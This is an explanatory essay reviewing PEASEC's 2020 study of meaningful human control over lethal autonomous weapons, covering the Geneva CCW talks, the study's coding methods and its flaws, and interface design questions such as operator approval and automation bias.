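# PEASEC's research on lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

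## The Geneva talks, the idea of meaningful human control, and PEASEC

PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security) is a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany that combines computer science with peace research. Part of its work concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Much of the debate there is about "meaningful human control" (MHC), the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and authority to be responsible for a weapon's use of force. *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) analysed the 2018 round of those talks and drew lessons for weapon design. It remains the group's main work on the subject. Later studies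 covered marketing by arms makers, gender and race in the Geneva talks, and non-binding rules.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most of the debate starts from a definition by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and assists people caught up in armed conflict. In a paper for the Geneva delegates, the ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon "with autonomy in its critical functions". These functions are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. Other functions don't count, so a drone does not qualify just because it steers its own course, and a missile does not qualify just because it locks on to a target its operator has already picked.

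The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of object it should hit, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

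Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, is a real system of this kind. According to *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that is not an official position of the organisation, Phalanx detects, evaluates and responds within seconds, and an operator can hardly control it once it is active. In the ICRC's own account of such guns, a human supervises them and can cancel or suspend an attack. These descriptions can both be right, but because the operator has only seconds to intervene, most of the control over Phalanx lies in what people decide beforehand. The ICRC listed the usual constraints on such defensive weapons: a single task, a narrow class of targets (mainly objects and vehicles), limits on the area and duration of autonomous operation, and a procedure for switching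 the weapon off.

States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The characterisation in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group that conducts the Geneva talks, was still provisional in December 2025. The disagreement is largely about how broad the definition should be. A broad one could bring weapons that armies already own under new rules, while a narrow enough one would cover almost no existing weapons. The ICRC chose a broad definition so that experience with weapons already in service could inform rules for new ones. Russia argued in 2018 that the talks should deal with future systems with advanced artificial intelligence and leave existing ones alone. India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru thought too restrictive.

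### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 128 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office. The convention proper holds only general provisions. The actual bans and limits sit in five protocols, which UNODA summarises along these lines:

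- Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which states amended in 1996, restricts landmines, booby traps and similar devices.
- Protocol III prohibits the use of incendiary weapons against civilians.
- Protocol IV prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions after the fighting.

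A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and any party may propose a new one. Protocol IV is an encouraging precedent for advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons because states adopted its ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used one in war.

The obstacle is that every party must agree to a new protocol, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains. The CCW works by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One state can therefore block what all the others accept, including the meeting schedule. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount that in 2019 almost all states wanted 30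 days of expert meetings over the following two years. Only Russia objected, citing the convention's poor finances and asking for 20 days. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) concludes that states should negotiate a treaty elsewhere and decide by majority vote, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for such a treaty, but its description of the rule is accurate. It is harder to say whether leaving the Geneva talks would help. A vote can produce a stronger text, but the states building the weapons may never sign it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin add that a separate process needs a state willing to lead and pay for it, and that at the end of 2019 it was unclear which state that could be.

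### From informal meetings to guiding principles

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. They agreed to a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014, and UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists two more, in 2015 and 2016. These meetings could not bind anyone, and their chairs reported under their own responsibility.

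In December 2016, the CCW parties moved to more formal talks. The first decision in the *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) established a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS. Despite its name, the group is "open-ended", so observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend as well as all CCW parties. Campaigners and the ICRC take part alongside diplomats and submit their own papers. The conference planned ten days of meetings for 2017, but the group met for five.

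In 2018 the GGE met for ten days and agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's annual meeting endorsed all eleven that November. States affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions about their use because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also committed to legal reviews of new weapons, risk assessment during design and testing, and safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorists. They agreed to avoid describing the technology in human terms and to protect peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

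The eleventh principle concerns human–machine interaction, which should ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law. This interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. How much is required depends on "a range of factors", including the operational context. Governments that wanted a person to approve every strike could accept this wording, and so could those that thought careful programming was enough. The wording won consensus because it left that disagreement open, which is also why the principles decide so little.

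They also did not lead to negotiations. The Arms Control Association reported that states at the same November meeting could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument. Many states wanted a binding treaty. France and Germany proposed a political declaration that might develop into a code of conduct, and Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing law was sufficient.

### Meaningful human control

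The phrase "meaningful human control" (MHC) came from outside government. Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 essay *Filling the Empty Box* traces the group's case for MHC to an April 2013 paper on British policy. That November, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave diplomats a simple example. A person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else about the situation, is in the loop, but nobody would say that this person controls the attack.

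In a briefing for that year's Geneva meeting, Article 36 (2016) based the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly regard a machine that applies force with no human control as unacceptable. The second is that a person who merely presses the button is not exercising control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial. The word "meaningful" refers to that threshold but does not define it, so the group proposed four elements to begin to define it.

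The technology itself should be predictable, reliable and transparent. This means that users can expect it to respond in certain ways, that it seldom fails and causes little harm when it does, and that its operators can understand how it works.

Those who plan an attack also need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon and the surroundings. They must know which objects will match the target profile, including ones they don't intend to hit, and whether civilians are nearby. According to the briefing, predictability depends on both the weapon and its environment. In surroundings of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, and so less under control. By that measure, Phalanx, which engages missiles close to its own ship, is far easier to keep under control than the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area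 and needs no human approval of its specific targets.

The third element is timely human judgement and action. Someone has to decide to activate the weapon based on that information while it is still current. People may also need a way to intervene and stop a weapon that runs for long periods. The last element is accountability, which extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

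Article 36 tied meaningful human control to individual attacks because the laws of war require people to judge, for each attack, whether the objective is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If a machine is allowed to go from target to target for days, and its owners call the whole operation one "attack", the commander still makes a legal judgement, but it covers so much that it protects hardly anyone.

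States dispute the term for several reasons, the most obvious being its vagueness. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so one might mean control of the weapon and another control of each strike. Some thought a person must make every decision to attack, while others thought sound design and reliable functioning could amount to control. States also have a self-interested reason to be wary of the term, since a definition might outlaw part of their arsenal. UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre, who had found that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed minimum standard.

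Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states spelled out the content. This is fair, but by 2019 the main objection was to the word "control". Australia and the United States complained that it could be read in contradictory ways, and the United States preferred "human judgement", the language of its own military directive. The American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's 2019 report, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the ambiguity was part of MHC's initial appeal, since states far apart on a ban could all show interest in it. They also call the requirement, as it stood, "little more than an empty box". They propose varying the degree of control with the weapon and its use. People would choose the targets by default, and states would agree on exceptions, such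 as defensive systems that fire by themselves while a supervisor keeps a veto.

A definition would not settle everything, though. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. It affects even operators whose job is to review the computer's proposals, so a supervisor with a veto may never use it. Engineers as well as diplomats therefore need to consider how much information the screen shows, how long operators have to decide, and whether the system gives reasons.

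### Value-sensitive design and PEASEC

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building human values into technology from the start. Riebe and colleagues take it from the work of the American design researcher Batya Friedman, who defines values broadly as what a person or group considers important in life, so they need not be moral values. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as a project develops. In the conceptual investigation, they identify whom a technology affects, which values are at stake for those people and where the values conflict. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys or observation to learn how people understand the values and what they do in practice. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or hinder a value and look for better designs. For a weapon's control screen, designers might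 identify a conflict between speed and human judgement in the conceptual investigation, test how operators behave under time pressure in the empirical one, and compare ways of displaying a target in the technical one. Riebe and colleagues carry out only the conceptual investigation in their 2020 article.

PEASEC, headed by Christian Reuter, is part of TU Darmstadt's Department of Computer Science and studies weapons as well as cybersecurity, disinformation and undersea cables. Thea Riebe and colleagues place their article in technical peace research. They quote the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who describes this as applied research intended to support the political work of preventing war, reducing armaments and building confidence. Its practical aim is to give arms control the technical understanding it needs. The article came out of *IT Research of Concern*, a TU Darmstadt project that ran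 from 2019 to 2021. Reuter and Riebe, then his doctoral student, worked with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann on the risk that others misuse software research to cause harm. The project adapted VSD to assess such risks. Stefka Schmid, the second author of the 2020 article, also wrote with Riebe and Reuter on how artificial intelligence spreads between civilian and military research. Anja-Liisa Gonsior, a co-author of later work, now publishes as Anja-Liisa Krichbaum.

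## How the 2020 study analysed the Geneva debate

Riebe and colleagues examined what participants in the 2018 talks said and wrote to find out which values belong to meaningful human control. They used a form of discourse analysis inspired by the linguist Norman Fairclough. Discourse analysis studies how wording in texts shapes what people treat as true, normal or possible. On this view, wording matters long before states agree on a rule, because a delegate who writes that a weapon "decides" to attack has already moved some responsibility away from the commander who sent it.

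### The documents

The study used 43 documents. According to the article's table, 31 came from the talks: 14 working papers, ten country statements, four texts by campaigners and academics, the expert group's report on the year and two lists of participants. Of the other 12, four were US military material, consisting of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, two web pages from its research agency DARPA and an army interview with a general. The other eight were press articles and company statements, including a Samsung announcement about recruiting AI experts, an item about a Lockheed Martin drone-racing contest, and interviews with robot makers and with whistleblowers from the US drone programme.

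Riebe and colleagues included this material because they saw it as a point of reference for the delegates. That is a fair reason to read it, but they also counted it with the rest and did not break the results down by document type. At one point they report that participants in the talks mentioned other autonomous functions, such as cyberattack warning and supply logistics, but they cite a DARPA web page for both.

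Riebe and colleagues were also selective about states. According to Surber's *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (2018), more than 82 countries sent representatives to the August session, while the sample has papers or statements from 19 named states, some of them joint. They cut the number because many statements repeated each other and because they wanted to reflect who dominated the discussion. Western statements were also easier to obtain. The Group of Governmental Experts (2018) listed Algeria, Benin and Djibouti among the participants, but no African state appears in the sample under its own name. The closest the sample comes to African representation is a paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement and one by the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who worked at a South African research chair. The US government, by contrast, accounts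 for six of the 43 documents.

The authors built the sample to reflect which actors dominated the debate, so the results will show those actors as dominant. They acknowledge this when they ask readers to treat the frequencies as signs of relationships rather than absolute values.

The table also swaps the two sessions. It dates the British, French and Estonian–Finnish papers to April, but Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that archives the documents, lists them under August. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which the table places in August, is dated April. The study pools both sessions, so the error doesn't affect its totals, but anyone who used the table to trace how positions changed between April and August would get the order backwards.

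### Coding by hand

The researchers did the main analysis with RQDA, a free add-on to the statistics software R. It lets a researcher mark passages of a text on screen and attach labels to them, such as "predictability". Each marked passage is one coding. Some labels came from the documents and others from existing literature, mainly on network-centric warfare, a military doctrine that links dispersed people and machines in one network to act faster than the enemy. The labels fall into three groups: how a text describes the relation between people and weapons, which values it mentions, and which broader perspective it argues from, such as law or economics.

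Schmid did nearly all of this work. According to Riebe's dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), Schmid identified the documents, developed the codes and coded the texts, while Riebe supervised. The usual check is to have a second person code the same texts independently and measure how often the two agree. The study has no such measure, which the authors list among its limitations.

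That matters more for labels on which two readers could easily disagree, such as whether a sentence puts people above the machine or describes the two as partners. They will seldom disagree about whether a sentence mentions autonomy.

### Autonomy, and who is in charge

The researchers applied the label "autonomy" 168 times, and a third of these codings (56) referred specifically to selecting and targeting. Delegates repeatedly pointed out that a weapon has several functions, some autonomous and some not, so a machine that does most things by itself may still need a person's permission to fire. Britain objected that many participants wanted human control over "critical functions" without making clear what "select and engage" meant.

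Most speakers, like the ICRC, treated identifying a target as part of selecting it. Riebe and colleagues argue that identification should be treated as a separate critical function, because it comes before the final choice of a target and largely shapes it. Some weapons already identify targets autonomously and then wait for remote authorisation. The debate's focus on critical functions is among the study's more reliable findings, since it depends little on the coder's judgement and fits the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. Riebe and colleagues also found little technical detail in the debate. Speakers often mentioned sensors, but nobody referred to a specific type of deep-learning algorithm.

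The study used a six-label scale to code the relation between people and machines. The scale runs from passages that describe technology in human terms to passages that name meaningful human control. The study applied these labels 1,176 times in total.

| Label | Share | Codings (calculated from the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology described as human-like | 19.13% | 225 |
| Technology as a driving force | 8.25% | 97 |
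| Interaction between rough equals | 23.3% | 274 |
| Human above machine | 24.75% | 291 |
| Control, without "meaningful" | 21.34% | 251 |
| Meaningful human control | 3.23% | 38 |

The last three rows add up to about 49% and the first two to about 27%, so the authors conclude that the dominant view in Geneva put humans above technology. Their text also gives 27% for "interaction", but the chart gives 23.3%. The chart must be right, because its six shares add up to 100%, while those in the text add up to 103%. Riebe's dissertation repeats the error.

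The fifth row is a more serious weakness. Schmid gave the label "control" to every statement about control that did not call it meaningful, regardless of the speaker's view of it. A delegate who complained that "control" was too elastic a word to be useful could therefore count towards human superiority. Without that row, the codings are almost evenly split, with 329 putting humans on top and 322 giving technology the leading role. If anything, the 12 outside documents would raise the count for technology, since interviews with robot makers are likely to describe machines as living things. The texts often mention human control, but the two-to-one majority for human authority depends on counting every mention of control as support for that authority.

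### Who wanted "meaningful" control in 2018

Only 38 codings (3%) named meaningful human control. They include doubters as well as supporters, and the number is small partly because the label is narrow. A delegate could ask for a person to approve every strike without using the phrase. The 3% therefore does not measure support for the idea. The codings are more useful as evidence about the phrase itself, because the quotations show who used it and for what purpose.

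Brazil called meaningful control "the most promising avenue to explore", but added the condition that the person must be able to intervene and override the machine's functions when operationally possible. Pakistan wanted the group to work out how much human control would count as meaningful, and considered the use of autonomous weapons unethical and unlawful.

Campaigners went into more detail. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018) urged states to negotiate a ban treaty without delay and to specify the human control required over critical functions. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, began with a primer on the psychology of human reasoning and then set out different levels of control. Its necessary conditions included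 enough time to deliberate about the nature of a target. Another non-governmental text, *AI in Weapons: The Moral Imperative for Minimally-Just Autonomy* by Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, was not on the campaigners' side.

The sharpest doubts came from Estonia and Finland. Their joint paper argued that meaningful human control was hard to state in technical terms and that, to be meaningful, it need not take place at the moment force is used. Programming a weapon well in advance could then be enough. Estonia added in a separate statement that neither meaningful human control nor any similar notion reflected a new or emerging norm of international law. (The article labels the joint paper "ES/FI". ES is normally the code for Spain, which has no document in the sample.)

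Most of the article's examples of technology described as human-like or unstoppable come from the same paper. In it, Estonia and Finland imagined a system that could define its own ultimate goals "very much like humans do", and wrote that the talks should reflect the "undeniable direction of technological development". The published counts don't show how much of the 27% came from this paper.

The United States was sceptical for a different reason. It thought an operator might control a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it identified the key issue as whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". South Korea seemed to regret that the group was exploring the scope of meaningful human control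 instead of what it had to regulate, although this is the study authors' interpretation of a short quoted fragment.

France, which stood between the camps, asked for part of what "meaningful human control" covers without using the phrase. It said commanders must know how reliable and predictable a system is, and be able to assess this. Riebe and colleagues take such passages as a sign that states rejected the concept while accepting many of the technical requirements that define it. The quotations support this interpretation well. It is probably the article's most useful finding, because it suggests where negotiators could make progress without first agreeing on the term.

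The authors also claim that the only states to treat the concept as important were those that wanted a ban and were potential targets of such weapons. They illustrate this with Brazil and Pakistan, but two countries are too few to support the claim.

### Which values came up most

The researchers started with Article 36's elements of meaningful human control, looked for further values, and ended up with 23. Time was coded most often (77 times), followed by predictability (74), reliability (70), productivity (64), accountability (58), explainability (53) and safety (50). Security (32) and precision (31) were coded much less often. Intervention has 21 codings in the study's text but 22 in its chart, and accurate flow of information has 14.

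The order at the top means little, because only three or four codings separate one value from the next and a second coder could easily have reversed them. The authors acknowledge that the label for time also caught passages about warfare and empty phrases such as "in the meantime", which raised its count. Predictability and reliability do not have this problem, and their lead over the lower half of the list is large enough to survive a fair amount of disagreement between coders.

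The low score for intervention surprised the authors. It may be due more to the labels than to the delegates' views, because a sentence asking that operators keep control, or have enough time to stop an attack, could be labelled "control" or "time" instead. Brazil demanded an override, so at least one government cared a good deal about intervention.

### What the word associations measure

RQDA had no convenient way to test whether the values were associated, so the authors used a second method. They split the documents into 230 text files, removed punctuation and numbers, and reduced words to their stems ("predictable" and "predictability" both became "predict"). They then used tm, a text-mining package for R, to find stems that were associated at a level of 30% or more.

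"Predict" has an association of 78% with reliability, 56% with "agency", 46% with "dignity" and 43% with "human control". Precision is associated with efficiency (53%), "troop" (52%), and "Afghanistan", "Libya" and "cruel" (48% each). The study concludes that predictability and reliability support meaningful human control, while precision and efficiency have an ambiguous relationship with it.

The figure for "agency" is probably a correlation, although they explain it as 56% of all occurrences of "predict". The article doesn't name the command, but tm's tool for finding associated words is `findAssocs`, which returns "rounded correlations" above a limit that the user sets, according to R Documentation's *Find Associations in a Term-Document Matrix*. RDocumentation's *findAssocs*, for the version just before the one the authors cite, has the same wording. Feinerer (2025), in *Introduction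 to the tm Package*, explains associations as "terms which correlate". The correlation is calculated from how often each word occurs in each file.

A correlation and a share can differ a lot. Suppose that "predict" occurs once in each of 20 of the 230 files, and "agency" once in each of six of those 20 and nowhere else. The share of "predict" files that contain "agency" is 6/20, or 30%. The correlation compares the overlap with what chance would produce:

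r = (230 × 6 − 20 × 6) / √(20 × 210 × 6 × 224) ≈ 0.53

Someone who read 0.53 as a share would think the words appeared together in more than half of the "predict" files, but they did so in fewer than a third. Reading the figure as a share can also understate the overlap. The user rtw30606 (2012) showed the calculation with five tiny documents in *findAssocs()*, a post to the R mailing list. Three of the four documents that contain "word2" (75%) also contain "word3", but the function returns 0.61.

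The article's figures mostly fit the correlation reading. The association between "precision" and "efficiency" is 53% in both directions, which is always true of a correlation but would be a coincidence if the figures were shares. The figures for "efficiency" and "military" fit less well. "Efficiency" is linked to "military" at 67%, but when the authors discuss "military", the strongest association they mention outside weaponry and military vocabulary is "civilian", at 44%. They may have left "efficiency" out of that list, or the software may have treated different forms of a word separately.

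The link between predictability and reliability holds on either reading, since 0.78 is a high correlation. It is also unsurprising, because people who discuss weapons tend to name the two together. The negative findings are weaker. The study infers from a lack of correlation that speakers did not mention efficiency alongside control, ethics or humanitarian law, but two words can often appear together without being correlated. If "weapon" occurred in 90% of all files (207 of 230) and 90% of those with "predict" (18 of 20), the correlation between the two words would be exactly zero. "Control" and "law" are both among the most common words in these documents, so this problem could affect them.

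Rare words have the opposite problem. "Afghanistan", "Libya" and "cruel" have little in common, so their identical scores suggest that they occur in the same few files, perhaps in a single paper. Such scores are weak evidence against precision as a value. A weapon that hits only what its operator intends is easier to control, and the authors connect accuracy with the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

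### Ethics, law and network-centric warfare

The third group of labels recorded how people framed their arguments. Ethics was coded most often (395 times), followed by international law (349), military operating structure (249), warfare (175), economics (167), network-centric warfare (164) and military advantage (149). The authors pair law with ethics and military thinking with economics, and conclude that the second pair does not necessarily support meaningful human control.

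Ethics ranks first partly because of how the study divides its labels. The military frame is spread over several labels, and three of them (operating structure, warfare and military advantage) add up to 573 codings, although some passages may be counted more than once. Ethics includes a sub-label for the principles of humanitarian law, with 205 codings, so much of what the study counts as ethics may be legal language. Canada, for instance, wanted compliance with humanitarian law to be the constant reference point. Ethical and legal vocabulary appeared throughout these documents, but the counts do not show that it outweighed military reasoning.

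The authors see network-centric warfare as a rival to human-centred control. The doctrine, which Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out in 1998, relies on decentralisation and speed. Meaningful human control assumes a hierarchy, with a person at the top who understands the situation and has time to judge it, and waiting for that judgement slows the network down.

This argument is plausible, and Riebe and colleagues make it cautiously, writing that a human-centred hierarchy "may contradict" such a network. The 164 codings add less support than they seem to, because the researchers were bound to find a good deal of network-centric warfare in the debate. They drew up their labels using the literature on that doctrine, and they gave the United States extra room in the sample partly because of its leading role in it.

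Commanders also have their own reasons to want control. A network that quickly destroys the wrong target is of no use to them, which is why the American paper for the August session strongly emphasised avoiding unintended engagements. The conflict is over how long a person may take before an attack. Both sides appear in the word associations for "time", which correlates with "faster" at 0.36 and with "deliberately" at 0.30.

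## What the study asks of weapon designers

How long a person can think before an attack depends partly on how engineers build the weapon. Riebe and colleagues assume that engineers can build the elements of meaningful human control into the technology, and they end their article by proposing ways to do it. To leave time for judgement, a weapon should not fire automatically once its software marks a target as identified. The operator should be able to intervene, and the screen might require a yes or no before every attack. The screen should also list the steps the software took to identify the target, which the authors expect to help with reliability, predictability, accurate information and explainability.

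Other proposals concern the work done beforehand. Operators should receive sufficient training. Developers of deep-learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, should record and evaluate the individual steps of its training, test the result and watch for bias. The authors also want a research culture of openness about systematic errors, for instance in image analysis. The proposals together take up little more than a page and are worded cautiously. For example, a yes/no question "may ensure human authority".

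### One attack from start to finish

NATO divides deliberate targeting into six phases, as the researcher Merel Ekelhof explained at a Geneva session in April 2018 (Digital Watch, *The human-machine relationship*, 2018). The debate has concentrated on the fifth phase, in which forces plan and carry out the mission. During that phase, they follow a cycle called "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess".

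A drone is searching a road for a mobile rocket launcher. In the "find" step, its software picks out a warm, truck-shaped object. Its training determines what it recognises, so the recording, testing and attention to bias matter most here. If nearly all the launchers in the training images stood in open desert, the software may do badly in a village, and good records would help engineers discover why. In the "fix" step, the system works out what the object is and where it is. The list of steps could show the operator that the match rests on heat and outline, but not on a radar signal. While the drone "tracks" the vehicle, the operator can look for people nearby, and may notice that the vehicle is a crane lorry rather than a launcher.

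"Target" means choosing a weapon and checking the attack against orders and the law. The software could go straight from identification to firing at this step, but the researchers want a person to answer yes or no. After a yes, the drone "engages", and the operator should still be able to call off the attack for as long as the munition allows. To "assess" the strike, the unit compares the result with what the screen showed, and an honest report of any mistake can go back to the developers.

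The article does not specify what happens if the operator gives no answer. This matters because the attack would go ahead if the operator only had a veto, but not if the weapon needed approval. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Puscas (2022), in the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and that their displays were confusing and at times wrong.

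### Fifty seconds per target

Suppose the drone's software proposes 12 targets in ten minutes, which leaves 50 seconds for each. An operator might need 15 seconds to read why the software picked the object, 15 to compare this with the live picture, 20 to look for civilians, 20 to check the target against orders and restrictions, and 5 to answer. A full check would then take 75 seconds, so one operator could complete eight in ten minutes. The other four targets would have to wait or get only a partial check. Even without the search for civilians, each check would take 55 seconds, which is still more than the 50 available.

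A second operator would double the time per target to 100 seconds but require more staff. Designers could also limit the software to eight proposals every ten minutes, which would slow the system. Because of these trade-offs, Riebe and colleagues tell developers to weigh the chance to intervene against rapid action. They prioritize the operator's situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and being able to foresee what comes next.

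A longer explanation on the screen may not help. Puscas warns that explanations can add to an operator's workload in intense operations, and can persuade people when they should check further. If the screen shows an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% means. But Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over. Designers therefore have to choose carefully what goes on the list, and the 2020 article gives them little guidance on how.

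Efficiency also conflicts with predictability. A drone that may roam further, accept weaker matches or adjust its software during the mission will probably find more launchers, but its operator will know less about what it will do. Riebe and colleagues inferred this tension from word associations, which are weak evidence, but one American rule shows it in practice. As the United States explained in 2018, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time its commander intended must break it off or ask for new instructions, because the situation may have changed, for example through a ceasefire. The rule makes the weapon more predictable but prevents some attacks that would have succeeded.

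### Pressing the button by reflex

The same American paper warned about operators who approve recommended strikes by reflex, and a compulsory yes/no question encourages that habit. The more reliable the automation, the worse automation bias gets and the less likely people are to notice when the machine fails. If the software in the example is wrong about one target in a hundred, a mistake will come up about every 83 minutes, and the operator has to stay alert for it the whole time. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect a supervisor to stay that vigilant. Trust in the machine contributed to the 1988 disaster in which the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. A badly designed display had given them the impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship.

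Riebe and colleagues suggest that requiring operators to confirm or refuse an attack might reduce automation bias. There is some support for giving operators an active task. Puscas reports British defence ministry advice that an interface should keep them mentally engaged by having them search for defined objects or explore anomalies. A designer could, for instance, require the operator to mark any people near the target before the yes button becomes available.

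The American answer is to automate basic tasks so the operator has more time to understand the broader situation. If software checked each target against orders and restrictions, the operator in the example could complete ten checks instead of eight. But the operator would then also be relying on the computer to apply those orders and restrictions.

Training helps up to a point. A psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded from experience with systems like Patriot that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But even well-chosen and well-trained people make more errors the longer they supervise, and software that keeps learning may behave differently in the field from the version they trained on. Requiring an operator to approve an attack is probably safer than allowing ten seconds to veto it, but it does not guarantee that the operator has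 thought about the decision.

### Control before the attack

M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, would rather certify weapons than require human control over each use. Her opinion piece *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019) describes how American fighter pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones over northern Iraq in 1994 and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings argues that time pressure makes such errors likely, and that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

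Cummings proposes two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage the target better than people could in similar circumstances. Cummings also wants to end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

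Cummings concedes that engineers did not know how to predict when machine-learning vision would misidentify something, so weapons that depend on it could not have passed the test. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but a commander cannot use a better average score to predict how a weapon will behave in surroundings where nobody has tested it. Certification also takes place before an attack, so the weapon or a person would still have to notice if a family had just walked up to the target.

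Another of Cummings's cases is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An American aircraft struck the building because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review process had missed the error. Better guidance would not have prevented the bombing, which supports Riebe and colleagues' view that precision alone is not enough. But a yes/no question in the cockpit would not have prevented it either, unless the screen had shown the pilot that the building was an embassy.

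In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) uses the way air forces work to argue that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Her example, which Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) summarises in a primer on value-sensitive design for these weapons, is an F-16 pilot. The pilot has not gathered or analysed the intelligence, and trusts superiors to have validated the target, the onboard computer to suggest when to release the bomb, and the guidance system to steer it. Expecting one drone operator to make the whole judgement from a screen therefore means asking more of that operator than air forces ask of pilots.

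Riebe and colleagues partly agree. They cite Ekelhof and want more attention to testing and other procedures outside the mission. Control through procedures is also close to the original concept. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, one early contributor said that the term referred to processes and rules, not physical control of a weapon. But when many people share control, each may have only part of the information. In 1994, one controller on the American radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but another, who was in contact with the fighters, did not know this. Someone close to the attack still needs the information and the authority to stop it.

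More recent work treats control as having several forms and degrees. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control, since most policy proposals rely on human control or judgement to reduce the risks. The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that unpredictable software reduces control but does not necessarily end it. How much of a reduction is acceptable depends on factors such as the size of the explosive charge, the range, whether civilians have left the area and whether the software can change during a mission. Miller would ban weapons that leave people out entirely but might accept some that a person merely supervises. Designers who know a weapon is unpredictable share the moral responsibility for what it does. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control of AI by the US Defense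 Department, although the American delegation had resisted the term in Geneva.

### An untested design

Riebe and colleagues did not test whether the 2020 proposals would work. They carried out only the conceptual part of value-sensitive design, so they had no prototype and observed no operators. A small experiment could compare a veto, a yes/no question, and a yes/no question with a list of detection steps. Researchers would include some false targets among those the system proposes and count how many the operators caught at different speeds.

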